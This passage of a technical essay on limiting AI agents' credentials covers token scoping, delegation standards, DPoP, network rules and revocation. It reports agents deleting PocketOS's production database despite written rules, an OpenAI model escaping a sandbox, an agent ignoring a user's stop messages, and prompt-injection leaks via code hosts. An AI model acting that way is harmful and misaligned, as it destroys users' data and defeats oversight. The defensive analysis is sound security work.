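On GitHub, an older "classic" token with the general repository scope covers every private repository its owner can open. With a newer fine-grained token, the owner selects particular repositories and chooses read or write access for code, issues and other types of data. The same permissions apply to every selected repository, so a developer who wants an agent to change one repository but only read five others needs two tokens.

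Amazon's cloud lets a program narrow a role when it requests temporary keys, by attaching a session policy. The temporary keys permit only what the role and the policy both allow:

P(session) = P(role) ∩ P(policy)

If the role can manage every server and storage bucket, and the session policy allows reading one bucket, the temporary keys can only read that bucket. A mistake in the session policy can't add a permission that the role lacks. The developer could therefore set up a role, keep the long-lived cloud key on the laptop, and use it there to issue temporary keys with narrow permissions for each agent session.

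### Forty repositories or one

Suppose the developer has forty private repositories and the agent works on one of them. The token the developer copied from the laptop can write to all forty. Under the earlier invented figures, the token has about a 5.9% chance a year of leaking from the second machine. Suppose also that each repository independently has a 10% chance of containing a working key to some other service.

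| Tokens on the second machine | Repositories the agent can read | Repositories it can change | Chance that at least one contains another key | Expected repositories exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to all forty | 40 | 40 | 98.5% | 2.37 |
| Write access to one, read access to five others | 6 | 1 | 46.9% | 0.36 |
| Write access to one | 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 0.06 |

The fourth column is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of readable repositories. The last column is n times the 5.9% chance of a leak. Narrowing the token reduces the expected loss by a factor of forty, though it doesn't make a leak less likely. A thief is also much less likely to find a key to something else.

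The read-only token in the middle row accounts for most of that row's risk of revealing another key, because read access is enough to find one.

The narrow token takes the developer some time to manage, because they have to create a new token or edit the old one whenever the agent moves to another repository. Someone who does this every day will be tempted to give one token access to all forty repositories.

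### Giving a sub-agent a narrower token

An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. If it gives them its own token, each can do everything the parent agent can. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specified in the internet standard RFC 8693, can let the parent pass on fewer permissions. A program sends a token to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for a different one.

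The standard distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the program from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program. Using the developer's copied token is like impersonation because the code host attributes every request to the developer.

Suppose the developer's agent starts a sub-agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, and the code host accepts tokens from an authorization server that supports delegation. The exchange could go as follows:

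1. The parent agent has a token that lets it read issues and change code in the repository on the developer's behalf.
2. The parent sends this to the authorization server as the subject token, which represents the person the work is for. It also sends an actor token, which identifies the sub-agent. It names the code host as the target and requests only the scope for reading issues.
3. The server authenticates the parent, validates both tokens and decides whether the sub-agent may act for the developer. The subject token can help here, since it may contain a `may_act` entry that names an eligible party.
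4. The server issues a new token. It should state how long the token lasts, and it must state the scope if that differs from the one requested.
5. The parent passes the new token to the sub-agent, which attaches it to its request to the code host.
6. The code host checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service. It reads the developer's name as the subject and the sub-agent's as the actor, then accepts the request if it falls within the scope.

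| Entry | Parent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Developer | Developer |
| Current actor | Parent agent | Sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Parent agent |
| Scope | Read issues, change code | Read issues |
| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes |

The actors appear in an entry called `act`. Each new actor's entry contains the previous one, so the token can record the history of the delegation. But RFC 8693 requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. If the developer wants to refuse any request that passed through a particular agent, the authorization server has to apply that rule when it issues the token.

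The standard allows narrowing but doesn't require it. In both full examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scopes as the old one. The exchange also leaves the old token valid, so it matters which agent makes the request. If the parent gave its own token to the sub-agent to exchange for a narrower one, the sub-agent would end up with both.

The `act` entry also does not prove who sent a request. It records only the party to which the server delegated the developer's authority. If the new token is a bearer credential, the parent can keep a copy and use it, and the code host will attribute those requests to the sub-agent.

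Standards for longer delegation chains are less settled. South warns that when agents delegate to other agents, there is no clear mechanism for narrowing scope at each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path across several token exchanges, and defines six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing systems also record the acting party inconsistently. Both documents are drafts, so a developer whose agents work across several companies can't yet rely on every service to process the chain correctly.

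Even a narrow token can remain valid after the subtask it was issued for ends. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that addresses this "lingering authority" by giving the agent a time-limited token for each subtask and withdrawing it as soon as the subtask is complete.

### Permission and authority

A written scope lists what a service will do directly for whoever holds the credential, but other people and programs may do more in response. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro call the direct actions permission and define authority as all the effects a program can cause, whether directly or through others. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although nobody has changed its permissions.

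The authority a key gives always includes what the key permits, and it can be much larger. The mail grant, for example, exposes password-reset links. If the developer has accounts on sixty websites, and forty-five of them let anyone with the link choose a new password, the grant gives authority over those forty-five accounts as well as the mail account, though the consent page mentions only the mail service.

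An attacker who can read a developer's email can take over other accounts that allow password resets by email, since anyone can request a reset link. A grant that allowed sending mail but not reading it would let an attacker write to people in the developer's name, but it wouldn't reveal the links. So a developer who chooses read-only access as the cautious option still leaves those accounts exposed. If the grant also allows deletion, the attacker can remove the reset messages before the developer sees them.

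The one-repository token has a similar problem. Many repositories have an automated build, in which a server runs the project's own scripts whenever the code changes. That server often has a cloud key so that it can publish the result. An agent that can change the scripts may be able to make the server print or use the key. A token that permits changes to only one repository may therefore give authority over the cloud account, unless somebody has to review changes before the server runs them with the key.

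Miller and Shapiro think it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and see an enormous difference between the two. Authority is the better one for a developer to limit because it determines the possible damage, but it is harder to calculate. Assuming that every program will pass on anything it can gives an upper limit. A lower, more useful estimate takes account of how particular programs behave. For instance, the fifteen websites that require a second factor don't hand over an account to someone who has only the link.

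How the developer hands over a task also affects how much authority the task requires. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, so the program needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which could work without access to anything else. Connecting an agent to the whole mailbox to find the invoices is like using `cp`. Forwarding the invoices to the agent is like using `cat`, and it keeps the reset links away from the agent.

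### PocketOS and the domain token

The agent that deleted PocketOS's storage volume on 24 April 2026 used a token created for adding and removing web domains. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for a token and found the domain token, which Crane had created. With a single request, it then deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

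Crane blames Railway for how much the token could do. He writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him when he created this one. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

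Railway's *Public API* lists four types:

| Token | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can do in all their workspaces |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approved for an outside app |

Abdelwahab is right that Crane could have limited the token by resource. But Crane's complaint about operations seems to hold, because the three token types that users create by hand differ only in the resources they cover. The documentation describes no way to restrict one of them to domain changes. A project token for the production environment, where Crane presumably managed his customers' domains, might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token for staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed those domains.

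Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When he asked it to explain afterwards, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the written rules clearly didn't stop the request. Railway's service checked only the token, which was valid.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. The company also announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on the website already did. Users can then undo even a deletion made with an overly broad token, provided somebody notices in time.

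Limiting what people can do doesn't necessarily limit what their tokens can do. Railway's *Access groups* explains how a company can restrict which projects each employee sees, but warns that this doesn't change what a workspace token can reach. An administrator who tightens staff access after an incident like this one has to review existing tokens separately.

### An $82,000 bill in two days

If a credential has no spending limit, its theft can lead to a large bill, as happened with a Gemini key in February 2026. The victim, a Mexican software firm with three developers, normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports, citing a developer's Reddit post, that a thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours by generating images and text. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*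 (2026) dates the theft to 11 or 12 February.

The developer described the rise in spending as a 455-fold increase, but that compares two days with a whole month. Daily spending rose from about $6 to about $41,000, a nearly 7,000-fold increase. Limiting the credential to fewer actions would have made little difference, because the thief used the models for their intended purpose. A spending limit of, say, $500 a month would have left plenty of room for the firm's own work.

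According to Tom's Hardware, customers of Google's AI Studio could at the time limit requests per minute or per day, and Google Cloud customers could ask for an alert when spending passed a certain level. But an alert doesn't stop the spending, and a limit on requests controls cost only loosely, since some requests cost far more than others. METR similarly lost about $600,000 worth of credits through a key whose spending it could not cap.

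Google added monthly spending caps for AI Studio projects on 16 March. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that the caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for any excess in the meantime. At the thief's average rate of about $29 a minute, that delay would have cost the firm about $286 beyond its cap. This is far less than the actual bill, although a faster thief would have cost the firm more.

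Spending caps may not always stop charges at the limit. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a user complains that a project with a €600 monthly limit reached €1,006.55 in May. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't establish why the limit failed. Google Cloud has since previewed caps that halt a project's use of a particular service when it reaches its budget. A developer who can't afford an overrun should probably set the cap well below the amount they could pay.

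A key can also gain permissions after its owner has published it. Google long treated some of its keys as public identifiers, which developers could safely put in a web page to display a map. When someone later enabled Gemini on the same project, the old key began to work for Gemini too, and nobody warned the developer (Willison, 2026). Researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages.

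Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) lists the Mexican firm's $82,000 bill among the cases Truffle heard about after publishing this research. It is uncertain whether the firm's key leaked this way. Google began rejecting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June. It planned to replace all standard keys there by September with a type that works only for Gemini by default. Until a service makes such a change, checking a key's scope only when it's created isn't enough.

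### The argument over narrow scoping

When Anthropic redesigned Managed Agents, it called narrow tokens an obvious mitigation but objected that they rely on an assumption about "what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that Claude keeps getting smarter. The objection is reasonable because few people choose a token's scope by working out everything it could lead to. They judge that the token is too limited to do much harm, which is partly a judgement about the skill of whoever uses it. If the model improves while the token stays the same, that judgement can become wrong without anyone noticing.

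One of Anthropic's assumptions about a model had already gone out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers made the harness clear the text at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. An unnecessary reset does little harm, but underestimating a token's power could expose a customer's data.

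A credential's scope limits what the service will accept, whoever is asking. If a token permits only reading, the code host rejects any attempt to write, however the request is worded. Rashidi's survey includes some supporting evidence from the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a fixed policy before they run. Its developers found that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time without a strict policy and 0% of the time with one. They assumed that nobody had compromised the checking software, and they tested tool calls rather than tokens, but a service that checks a token's scope applies the same kind of fixed rule.

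The two sides are mostly talking about different things, permission and authority. A token's permission, P(k), is the same for every model, but its authority, A(k), includes indirect routes, and a more capable model will probably find more of them. With write access to one repository, a weak model might only edit the code, while a stronger one might notice that the build server has a cloud key and change a script to obtain it. Anthropic's objection is therefore strongest for permissions that look small but give indirect access to other systems, such as reading mail or editing a build script. It is much weaker against a spending cap, since a $20 cap limits spending about equally for strong and weak models.

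The reply also depends on the service checking scope correctly. Google's map keys gained new powers because of how Google had designed them, without an attacker bypassing a check. Models that are good at finding software flaws may also find some in the code that enforces scope. These are reasons to add other protections, but they also apply to brokers, as the flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed.

Anthropic's solution keeps tokens out of the sandbox, which prevents theft but still lets the agent use them through a proxy. The agent may misuse them even without an attacker. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts, and found that none of the access-control papers in the survey addressed the problem. Hiding the developer's token won't stop an agent from using it to tidy up a repository that nobody mentioned. Limiting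 the token to one repository will stop the agent from using it to change others, but the agent could still make unrequested changes in that one.

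## Network segmentation and keys tied to one place

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with the developer's cloud key, but the thief can still use it from anywhere. The developer can use network restrictions to control what the agent's machine can contact and who can contact it, or have the cloud provider accept the key only from an approved place. Once a copy of the key has left the machine, network restrictions have no effect on it, and only the provider can refuse it.

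### Three directions of traffic

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. It can restrict traffic from outside to an agent's machine, and from that machine to other internal machines and the internet.

| Traffic | Route to a secret that a block closes | Route that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to the agent | A stranger opens the agent's control page and asks for its keys | The agent fetches an email that contains an attacker's instructions |
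| Agent to other internal machines | The agent reads keys on a home file server or logs in to the laptop | The agent uses the keys on its own machine |
| Agent to the internet | A program sends a key to an attacker's server | The agent posts a key through an approved service |

Blocking traffic from outside would have prevented the March theft of METR's key, since the thief got in through a public website. It does little against prompt injection by email, because the agent's own machine opens the connection to the mail service, and firewalls normally let the responses back in.

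Restricting internal traffic matters most for services that require no key, such as some home file servers. Many home routers offer a guest network separate from the main one, and the developer could put the agent's machine there. On a cloud instance, the main internal concern is the metadata service, which supplies the keys of any attached role. The developer can block the agent's account from contacting it, but then the agent can't use the role directly.

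### METR's public viewer

A machine that accepts visitors from the internet needs especially tight limits on what it can reach internally. In May 2026, METR inadvertently exposed a way to run read-only database queries through its public website, where people can read transcripts of its evaluations. The queries covered public data by default, but a visitor could exploit a bug to reach unpublished results. METR had meant the database to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive models had ended up there.

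An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR took the query service offline and paid a bounty. Around the same time, attackers were probing METR's public systems, making heavy use of agents to search for flaws. They tried the query service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR had earlier turned off nearly all its public services, including this one, after a tip-off about the attackers, but it turned this one back on a few days later without noticing the bug.

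An attacker would not have needed to steal a key, because the website had its own access to the database and would have run the query for them. METR now keeps public applications in an environment separate from its internal infrastructure, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. This protects data that stays on the internal side, but staff could still copy sensitive output into the public environment by mistake, much as it had ended up in the viewer's database.

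### Egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine may contact. Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted or AI-generated code, gives code unrestricted internet access by default, but customers can supply a list of approved hosts. When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally names the host it is contacting. Vercel checks this name against the list and rejects an unapproved connection before any data passes.

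Egress control helps when malware tries to send the developer's keys to an attacker's server, but much less when the attacker can collect them from an approved host. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes two attacks of this kind. In 2025, an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public code repository. An agent that read the issue copied material from private repositories into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could view. In 2026, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on build servers, and they leaked secrets through the code host. Coding agents need access to the code host, so a list of approved hosts would probably have allowed both leaks.

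An approved service can also have a flaw that gives access to the rest of the internet. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the OpenAI model first escaped its sandbox through a vulnerability in a package proxy, a server that fetches software for machines without direct internet access. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), the proxy was on the sandbox's list of approved services. In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server (Smalley, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, 2026).

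For each service on the list, the developer should ask what the agent could publish there and what the service could fetch or forward. A credential broker at the network's edge can inspect individual requests as well as destinations, but this requires more detailed rules.

### A stolen copy works from any network

Suppose the developer restricts all three kinds of traffic, but the cloud key leaks in a public comment on the code host. A thief copies it and sends the cloud provider a request from their own computer. That request never passes through the developer's network, so no firewall there can block it.

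Trend Micro reports that in March 2026 an attacker used a stolen OAuth token to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, which often contain keys. With the token, the attacker could enter through a public service without first breaking into Vercel's network.

The formula for reach can show what has to change. Let P(k, x) be everything a service permits when key k arrives from place x. For a bearer credential, the place makes no difference:

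P(k, x) = P(k) for every x

A sender-constrained credential works only with proof of a second secret or from an approved place. If S is the set of approved places, or of machines that have the second secret, then

P(k, x) = P(k) if x is in S, and P(k, x) = ∅ otherwise

The symbol ∅ means the service permits nothing. The service must enforce this rule because it receives every request made with the key, including the thief's.

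### Source-address rules

The simplest way to tie a key to one place is to list the network addresses from which a service will accept it. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, which provides an AI chatbot, and used them against more than 700 organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Okta, which sells identity software, was a Drift customer, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its customer database at Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because it came from an address Okta had not approved.

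This is good evidence for address rules, since the same attackers succeeded elsewhere with tokens from the same theft, but it is one company's account of its own defences. The rule would not have stopped the attackers if they had sent their requests from inside Drift's network, because Okta had to allow Drift's addresses for the chatbot to work.

Address rules suit programs better than people, because a program typically connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses. Drift published its range in advance, so customers could have added it to an allowlist. Okta had to route its staff through a private network with known exit addresses, which it says took significant effort. Many services don't offer address rules. Okta's product does, and STIG Viewer's *Okta Identity as a Service (IDaaS) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) tells administrators to accept API tokens only from known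 ranges.

The timing of the address check also matters. Okta warns that it evaluates network rules at sign-in, so an application session can continue after the user moves to an unapproved network. A thief who copies a session cookie may therefore be able to use it from elsewhere, unless the application rechecks the address on later requests.

### One cloud key on two machines

Suppose the developer's second machine is a rented server with a fixed public address, and the laptop is at home with a different one. Both have a copy of the same long-lived cloud key. Amazon's access policies can check a request's source address with the `aws:SourceIp` condition, which AWS suggests for limiting access to expected networks. The developer attaches a policy to their cloud user that denies requests from any address except the server's.

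| Who sends a request with the key | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent on the second machine | Accepted | Accepted |
| The developer on the laptop | Accepted | Refused |
| A thief elsewhere with a copy from either machine | Accepted | Refused |
| An intruder running commands on the second machine | Accepted | Accepted |

The key still authenticates requests as the developer's, but now only if they come from the second machine's address. A copy stolen from the laptop is useless unless the thief can also send traffic through that server.

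The earlier invented figures, which put the yearly risk of a leak at about 6.9%, give a rough idea of the benefit. The address rule removes the laptop's share. That leaves 4% from running the agent and 2% from the new machine's weaknesses, for a total of 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or about 5.9%. Suppose that in half of the remaining cases the attacker gets only a copy of the key and can't run anything on the server. The rule stops those too, so the risk that an attacker can use the key falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3.0%.

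The developer also has to make sure that the key can't be used to remove the rule. If the key permits changes to the account's policies, an intruder on the second machine can delete the rule, or create a new user to whom it doesn't apply, and then work from anywhere. The rule then fails the three-part test for a trust boundary, because the weaker side controls the check.

The rule also stops the developer from using this key on the laptop. They could add the laptop's address, but the provider would then accept the key from both places again. A better solution is a separate cloud user for each machine, with its own key and address rule. This takes more work, but the provider can then tell the two machines apart by key as well as by address.

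### Two machines behind one home address

A rule that accepts a key only from one IP address can't separate a laptop from a Mac mini in the same house. Home routers typically use network address translation (NAT), which replaces each device's private address with the router's single public one. The cloud provider sees the same address for the laptop, the Mac mini and a visitor's phone, so a rule that allows one of them allows all three. The rule still blocks a stolen copy of the key when a thief uses it from their own network, but malware on any device in the house can use the copy.

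NAT can also make legitimate use of keys look like theft. PacketMischief explains that if a cloud instance's traffic reaches the internet through a NAT device outside Amazon's network, the instance's keys appear to be in use from an address that doesn't belong to Amazon's rented machines. Amazon's threat-detection service may then report the keys as stolen.

A guest network usually won't help here, because it limits contact between devices but normally shares the router's public address. The developer could send only the Mac mini's traffic through a private network service with its own fixed exit address. The provider could then distinguish the two machines, as long as nobody else used that exit. Home internet providers may change a customer's address without notice, which would block the agent until the developer updated the rule.

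### Role keys that work only on their own instance

For the temporary keys that a cloud role supplies, the developer doesn't need to list addresses by hand. AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023) announced that each such key would carry two facts about the instance that received it: its private address and its virtual private cloud (VPC), the customer's own network inside AWS. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* shows how to compare them with the origin of each request:

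| Property of the key | Property of the request | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| VPC of the instance that received the key | VPC the request came from | Refuse |
| Private address of that instance | Private address the request came from | Refuse |

AWS advises against checking the private address alone, because different networks reuse the same private addresses and a thief could use a stolen key from a machine with the same address in another network. A policy can reasonably check only the VPC, because VPC identifiers are globally unique, but it would then accept the key from any machine in that VPC.

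The comparison works only when the request travels through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from the customer's network to an AWS service. A request sent over the public internet lacks two values the comparison needs, and AWS's sample policy refuses it. Customers therefore have to create an endpoint for every service the instance uses or exempt the services that lack one. A stolen key still works from anywhere on exempted services. One of AWS's sample policies exempts calls to IAM, the service that manages permissions, which would be a serious gap if the role could change permissions.

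A policy can also fail to restrict requests to one network because of how a condition is written. AWS offers an "if exists" version of each condition, which counts as met when the request lacks the value. If a developer tried to limit requests to one VPC using only this version, the policy would also permit requests from the public internet, since AWS includes the VPC value only when a request uses a VPC endpoint.

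### Mutual TLS

A network address is weak evidence of who sent a request, since every device behind a router can share it. A service can instead require a second secret that never leaves the approved machine. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, supports this. Normally only the server presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key, but in mutual TLS the client does too.

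*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how to tie a token to a client's TLS certificate. When the client requests a token, the authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token or stores the hash where the service can look it up. The client must use the same certificate when it presents the token, and the service must reject the request if the certificate doesn't match the hash. A thief who has only the token can't pass this check, because doing so requires the certificate's private key.

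The client can create its own certificate, so a small project doesn't need a certificate authority. But the service has to ask for the certificate during connection setup, before it has seen any token, so Campbell and colleagues expect that many services will use separate addresses for connections that require certificates. Mutual TLS also complicates using a broker that decrypts the agent's traffic. The agent's connection ends at the broker, so the broker needs the certificate and private key for the connection to the service.

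### A DPoP request, step by step

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) moves the proof from the connection into the request itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, designed it partly for applications that can't easily use mutual TLS, such as those that run in a browser. The standard is RFC 9449. Suppose the developer's mail service supports it, and a mail program on the second machine wants to read the inbox:

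1. The program creates a private key, which it uses to sign, and a public key, with which anyone can check the signatures.
2. It asks the authorization server for an access token and attaches a signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key. The server issues a token tied to a hash of that key.
3. To read the inbox, the program writes a new proof. This contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The program signs it with the private key.
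4. The program sends the token and the proof to the mail service in separate headers.
5. The mail service verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. It checks that the method and address match the request and that the proof is recent.
6. It then makes two comparisons, where pk is the public key in the proof, T is the token and H is the hash function:

H(pk) = the key hash tied to T

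H(T) = the token hash in the proof

The service must refuse the request if any check fails. The comparisons tie the token to one key and the proof to one token. In the worked example from Fett and colleagues, the client signs its proof seven seconds after the token becomes valid. The token lasts about an hour, but they recommend that servers accept each proof for only seconds or minutes.

A thief who has copied only the token can try several things:

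| What the thief sends with the token | Result |
|---|---|
| No proof | The service refuses, because it requires one |
| A proof signed with the thief's own key | The signature is valid, but the key's hash doesn't match the token |
| A proof that contains the developer's public key | The signature is invalid, because the thief lacks the private key |
| A proof captured from an earlier request | It works briefly for the same method and address, unless the service remembers identifiers it has already seen |

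The signature on a proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a thief who captured a proof for sending mail could attach a different message while the proof remained valid. Services can prevent this by rejecting repeated identifiers, but sharing the list of used identifiers may be hard when a service runs on many servers.

The mail service also has to support DPoP. A service that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must reject a DPoP token presented without a proof, but one that doesn't support DPoP will presumably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Even then, the authorization server can require a proof whenever the program uses its refresh token. A stolen access token would still work until it expired, but the thief couldn't use a stolen refresh token to get new ones. This would remove the longest-lasting risk to the developer's mail grant without any change to the mail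 service.

A developer can use DPoP only with services that support it, and many services that agents use are far from doing so. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. Of the servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which DPoP extends.

### An intruder on the approved machine

None of these methods stops an attacker who controls the second machine from using the key there. An address rule admits the attacker's requests because they come from the approved address. With mutual TLS or DPoP, the attacker can have the machine sign requests as the mail program does. They can also route traffic from their own computer through the machine, so their usual tools appear to run there. An attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection doesn't even need to control the machine, because the agent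 sends the request itself.

Where the private key is stored determines whether an attacker needs continued access to the machine to use a stolen token. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the token, the attacker can copy both and use them anywhere, like a bearer credential. Restoring a full backup onto another computer also copies both. Many computers have a security chip that can sign with a key without releasing it. If the key is kept there, the attacker has to go back to the machine for each new signature.

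An attacker can also get round this by signing DPoP proofs in advance with future times and taking them away. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied. Without such a value, proofs signed in advance for reading mail work only until the access token expires, because each proof contains the hash of a token that already existed when the proof was signed.

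Tying a key to machine M leaves R(M) unchanged but reduces the reach of everyone without access to M. This helps a lot because stolen keys are often sold or used in bulk long after the theft. An attacker who must keep working through one machine is easier to notice, and the developer can cut them off by unplugging it.

Okta's security chief, Bradbury, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack. Whether it would have depends on where Drift kept the private keys. If the attackers could have copied the keys along with the tokens, or used Drift's own systems to sign, DPoP would not have stopped them. Okta's more modest claim elsewhere, that controls like these make attacks harder and give defenders time, is easier to support.

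### The Agent Authenticator design

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines hardware-held keys with human approval. It is based on passkeys, which let people sign in to websites with a separate key pair for each site. The browser identifies the site the user is visiting, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works at the real one. But a person must confirm each use of a passkey, so an unattended agent can't use one.

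In this design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, outside the agent's account. The developer uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission expires. When the agent asks to do something, the harness reads the service's identity from the live connection, so the model can't supply a false one. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with DPoP proofs from the agent's key. For actions that the mandate marks as high-risk, the developer must also approve the specific request, on a phone if necessary.

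When the developer moves an agent from the laptop to a cloud machine, the design gives the agent a new key and a new mandate, which can permit no more than the old one. The laptop's key stays where it is, so the service can tell the two machines apart and revoke one without the other. Each signature also includes a counter, which helps reveal copying. If two machines used the same key, the service would eventually receive a number that had not increased, and it would revoke the credential.

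Nobody has tested this design, and Ganesan has not built a full version or reported any measurements. Ganesan instead considers five past incidents and judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two. One of the three is the s1ngularity attack, in which malware took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That judgement is plausible for services that accept the new keys, since the malware would have found no usable tokens for them on disk, but it could still have taken keys to other services that developers kept in files.

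The design also has a weakness on ordinary computers, where hardware can stop a program from copying a key but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it launched, and an administrator can defeat that check. The agent is one of those processes, so an attacker who misleads it can still get signatures for anything the mandate permits without further approval.

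### Agyn's network identities

Agyn, an open-source platform for running many agents inside an organisation, already gives each agent an identity on the network (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026). The platform starts a separate group of containers for each user and task and issues it a new certificate. The agent reaches the platform's services through an encrypted network that uses mutual TLS, so those services can identify the calling agent before any application code runs. The network blocks every connection that a policy does not explicitly allow. After an agent has been idle for a set time (five minutes by default), the platform stops it and deletes its identity.

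Agyn combines network segmentation with proof of identity. Two agents on the same physical machine can have different access, which a rule based on network addresses can't provide. A password copied from one agent also doesn't let an outsider onto the network. But the protection covers only services that accept Agyn's certificates. Public code hosts and mail services don't, so the agent's tools still need ordinary tokens to use them. Agyn keeps those tokens in separate containers from the one that runs the agent, but a bearer token leaked from a tool's container still works from anywhere.

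Unlike the Agent Authenticator, Agyn is working software, but Benkovich and Valkov do not report attacking it or measuring its security. Their evaluation is a table comparing five platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. They work for the company that makes Agyn, they chose the features, and the table uses the same symbol for partial support and unknown status. Their conclusion that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services therefore describes what they designed Agyn to do. Testing it would require taking over an agent's container and trying to obtain the tokens in neighbouring containers.

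## Revocation and expiry

A leaked token works until it expires or someone revokes it, which makes the service reject it before its expiry date. Stopping the agent or deleting its copy of the token doesn't disable a copy that a thief already has.

### Four ways to cut off an agent

| Action | Effect on the agent's machine | Effect on copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The agent sends no more requests, but its keys stay on the disk | None |
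| Delete the agent's copy of a key | Nobody can use the key from there, unless the machine has another copy | None |
| Revoke the key at the service | The key stops working | They stop working |
| Let the key expire | The key stops working at a time set in advance | They stop working |

Deleting a key from a machine removes the access the key gave that machine, but a thief who has copied the key can still use it. Once the key is revoked or expires, it no longer gives anyone access.

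Deleting every copy of a credential is also hard. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, on machines infected in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, each working secret appeared on average in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. In a separate scan of Docker registries, which store container images, GitGuardian found that about 18% had become inaccessible within weeks. Some of the credentials it had seen there still worked, so their owners had presumably hidden the files without revoking the credentials.

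The difference between stopping an agent and revoking its access also matters when there is no thief. Summer Yue had to run to her Mac mini because the agent deleting her email ignored the messages she sent from her phone. Deleting the agent's mail credential would also have required access to the Mac mini, but withdrawing the mail grant would not. Judging by how OAuth works, she could probably have withdrawn the grant from her phone, in her mail account's settings, if she had connected the mailbox that way. Yue did not describe trying this. The agent might also have kept working for a while with an access token it already had, so running to the Mac mini may still have been quicker.

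### How long a stolen key works

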